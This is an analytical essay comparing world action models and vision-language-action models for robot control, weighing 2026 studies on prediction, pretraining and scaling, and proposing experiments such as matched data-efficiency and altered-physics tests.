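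Tang and colleagues also altered the future images that their models generated. Adding noise to these images changed the robot's movements by less than 1%, but reversing their order lowered success under changed conditions by 24 to 32 points. The models evidently used the order of events but little of the detail. This counts somewhat against Ye and colleagues' view that better video leads directly to better actions, although the two teams studied different models.

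It also bears on whether a robot has to predict the future while it works. Some developers train a model to predict and then switch prediction off to save time. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) notes that their evidence for doing so came from familiar conditions. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, letting the policy use its predictions lowered scores by two to four points under familiar conditions but raised them by about 15 under changed ones.

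Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, concluded nearly the opposite, that world action models fit familiar conditions better and VLAs cope better with change. On LIBERO-Plus, a world action model without robot pretraining scored 51.5% and a comparable VLA scored 74.1%. But these were separate systems that differed in many ways besides prediction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, also compared separate systems and found that world action models were more robust. Tang and colleagues' result deserves more weight than either of these because they changed one thing at a time.

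Wang and colleagues' model scored only 33.8% with moved cameras and 39.8% with noisy images, which they attribute to its narrow single-arm data and its prediction of pixels. A rival model that uses features from V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of LeCun's model, scored 82.0% and 93.5% on the same tests. LeCun would expect that result, but the rival had also trained on far more single-arm data. On a real arm, Wang and colleagues' model finished 99 of 120 trials and π0.5 finished 66, though these two models also differed in pretraining.

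*VioLA* (2026) reports a case where a VLA did better than a world action model at handling objects. Its developers gave two VLAs and a world action model the same humanoid data and training budget. In handling objects, the VLA π0.5 made 51.4% of the possible progress and the world action model made 29.4%. But in whole-body movement, such as walking and sitting down, the world action model succeeded in all 30 trials and π0.5 in 20. The models had different pretraining here too, and π0.5's had included handling a great many objects.

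A cleaner experiment would use four policies of equal size, trained with identical robot data and computing power. Two would start from a video generator and two from a vision-language model, and one of each pair would also learn to predict. The advantage would be attributed to prediction if both predictive policies outperformed the other two, or to starting from video if both video-based policies did. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) already describes swapping the starting model within a single framework, so the experiment is practical. A fifth policy that predicted features instead of pixels would test LeCun's version of the forecast.

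### Whether robots will outgrow the help

Generalist considers it a crutch to start from a model already trained on video or language. It writes that world models were in fashion in early 2026, as vision-language-action models (VLAs) were from 2023 to 2025, and that both fashions start from a method instead of a goal. The company thinks training from scratch works better once there is enough data and computing power.

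Some of DreamZero's results fit this view. After training on 12 to 40 hours of task-specific data, it still led the pretrained VLAs at packing fruit, but no longer led at folding shirts or clearing tables. Wang and colleagues also think enough varied data can make up for the weaknesses of either design.

However, Generalist's argument is mainly about what a model learns before it trains on physical data, and a model could start from scratch and still learn to predict. Repeating Ye and colleagues' comparison with 5,000 and 50,000 hours of data could test the argument. If DreamZero's lead shrank towards zero, prediction from video would help only when data is limited. If the lead held, Generalist would be giving up something useful.

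### New architecture or more scaling

DreamZero is odd evidence for the new-architecture forecast, because it is a standard video generator with a few added parts for reading the robot's state and producing actions, and it improves with size. Ye and colleagues write that better robots now depend mainly on better video generation, which sounds like a scaling forecast with video in place of text.

Companies are scaling such models with more data and compute. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* reports that Cosmos 3, the successor to the generator that failed in Meta's tests, was trained on 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million action samples. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a world model that improves with more training compute and is a transformer, the same broad kind of network as a language model.

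At a machine-learning conference in July, Pascale Fung of AMI Labs, LeCun's company, argued that predicting features has a structural advantage over generating video, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. Her argument would be weakened if video generators became reliable robot controllers through scaling alone.

The forecast therefore contains two claims that are better judged separately, that robots benefit from learning to predict and that scale cannot supply what is missing. DreamZero supports the first but not the second, because a bigger generator trained on more video supplied much of what was missing. A general-purpose model trained on text, images and video together could gain the same advantage, and supporters of general models would then say their forecast was right. *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models* (2026) goes further and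 suggests that any model with rich enough internal features might do as well, whatever its original training, which would make even learning to predict optional.

### Evidence that would strengthen or weaken the case

The new-architecture forecast expects predictive models to need much less data for the same success. Developers should test this with small datasets, because the difference is hard to see with large ones. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (2026) reports that five of six VLAs reached 97% to 99% on one part of LIBERO with all the demonstrations, but between 31% and 94% with only 50. Developers could train a matched pair of policies, one predictive and one not, on real tasks with 50, 100, 200 and 400 demonstrations. If the predictive policy reached 90% full-task success with a tenth of the data the other needed, that would be strong evidence for the new-architecture forecast,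 but a saving of a fifth would be consistent with every forecast.

Better handling of unfamiliar physics would be stronger evidence, but the tests described here hardly measure it because most of them change how a scene looks. An evaluator could instead fill an opaque bottle with sand, wax the table or stiffen a drawer, which would change how the scene behaves but not how it looks. A predictive policy should detect that the bottle has not risen as expected and adjust its grip. If it lost 10 points where its twin lost 40, that would be strong evidence for the forecast. If both lost 40, the predictive policy would probably have learned what scenes look like but little about force. The evaluator should repeat the test with touch sensors, in case the robot could not detect the difference without them.

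The boldest part of the forecast is that rival designs will stall, and so far the evidence is mostly against it. *ScaleVLA* reports gains from larger models with the robot data and the part that produces movements held fixed. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly doubled its predecessor's score on real tasks in two months. Ye and colleagues report zeros for large VLAs, but those results come from one recipe and a short training run.

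Convincing evidence that vision-language-action models (VLAs) had stalled would come from real robots in unfamiliar homes. Their full-task success rate would change by no more than two or three points when developers made the models ten times larger and trained them on ten times as much varied data, while a predictive model with the same resources kept improving. If VLAs instead exceeded 99% success on ordinary chores without learning to predict, housework, at least, would not require a new architecture.
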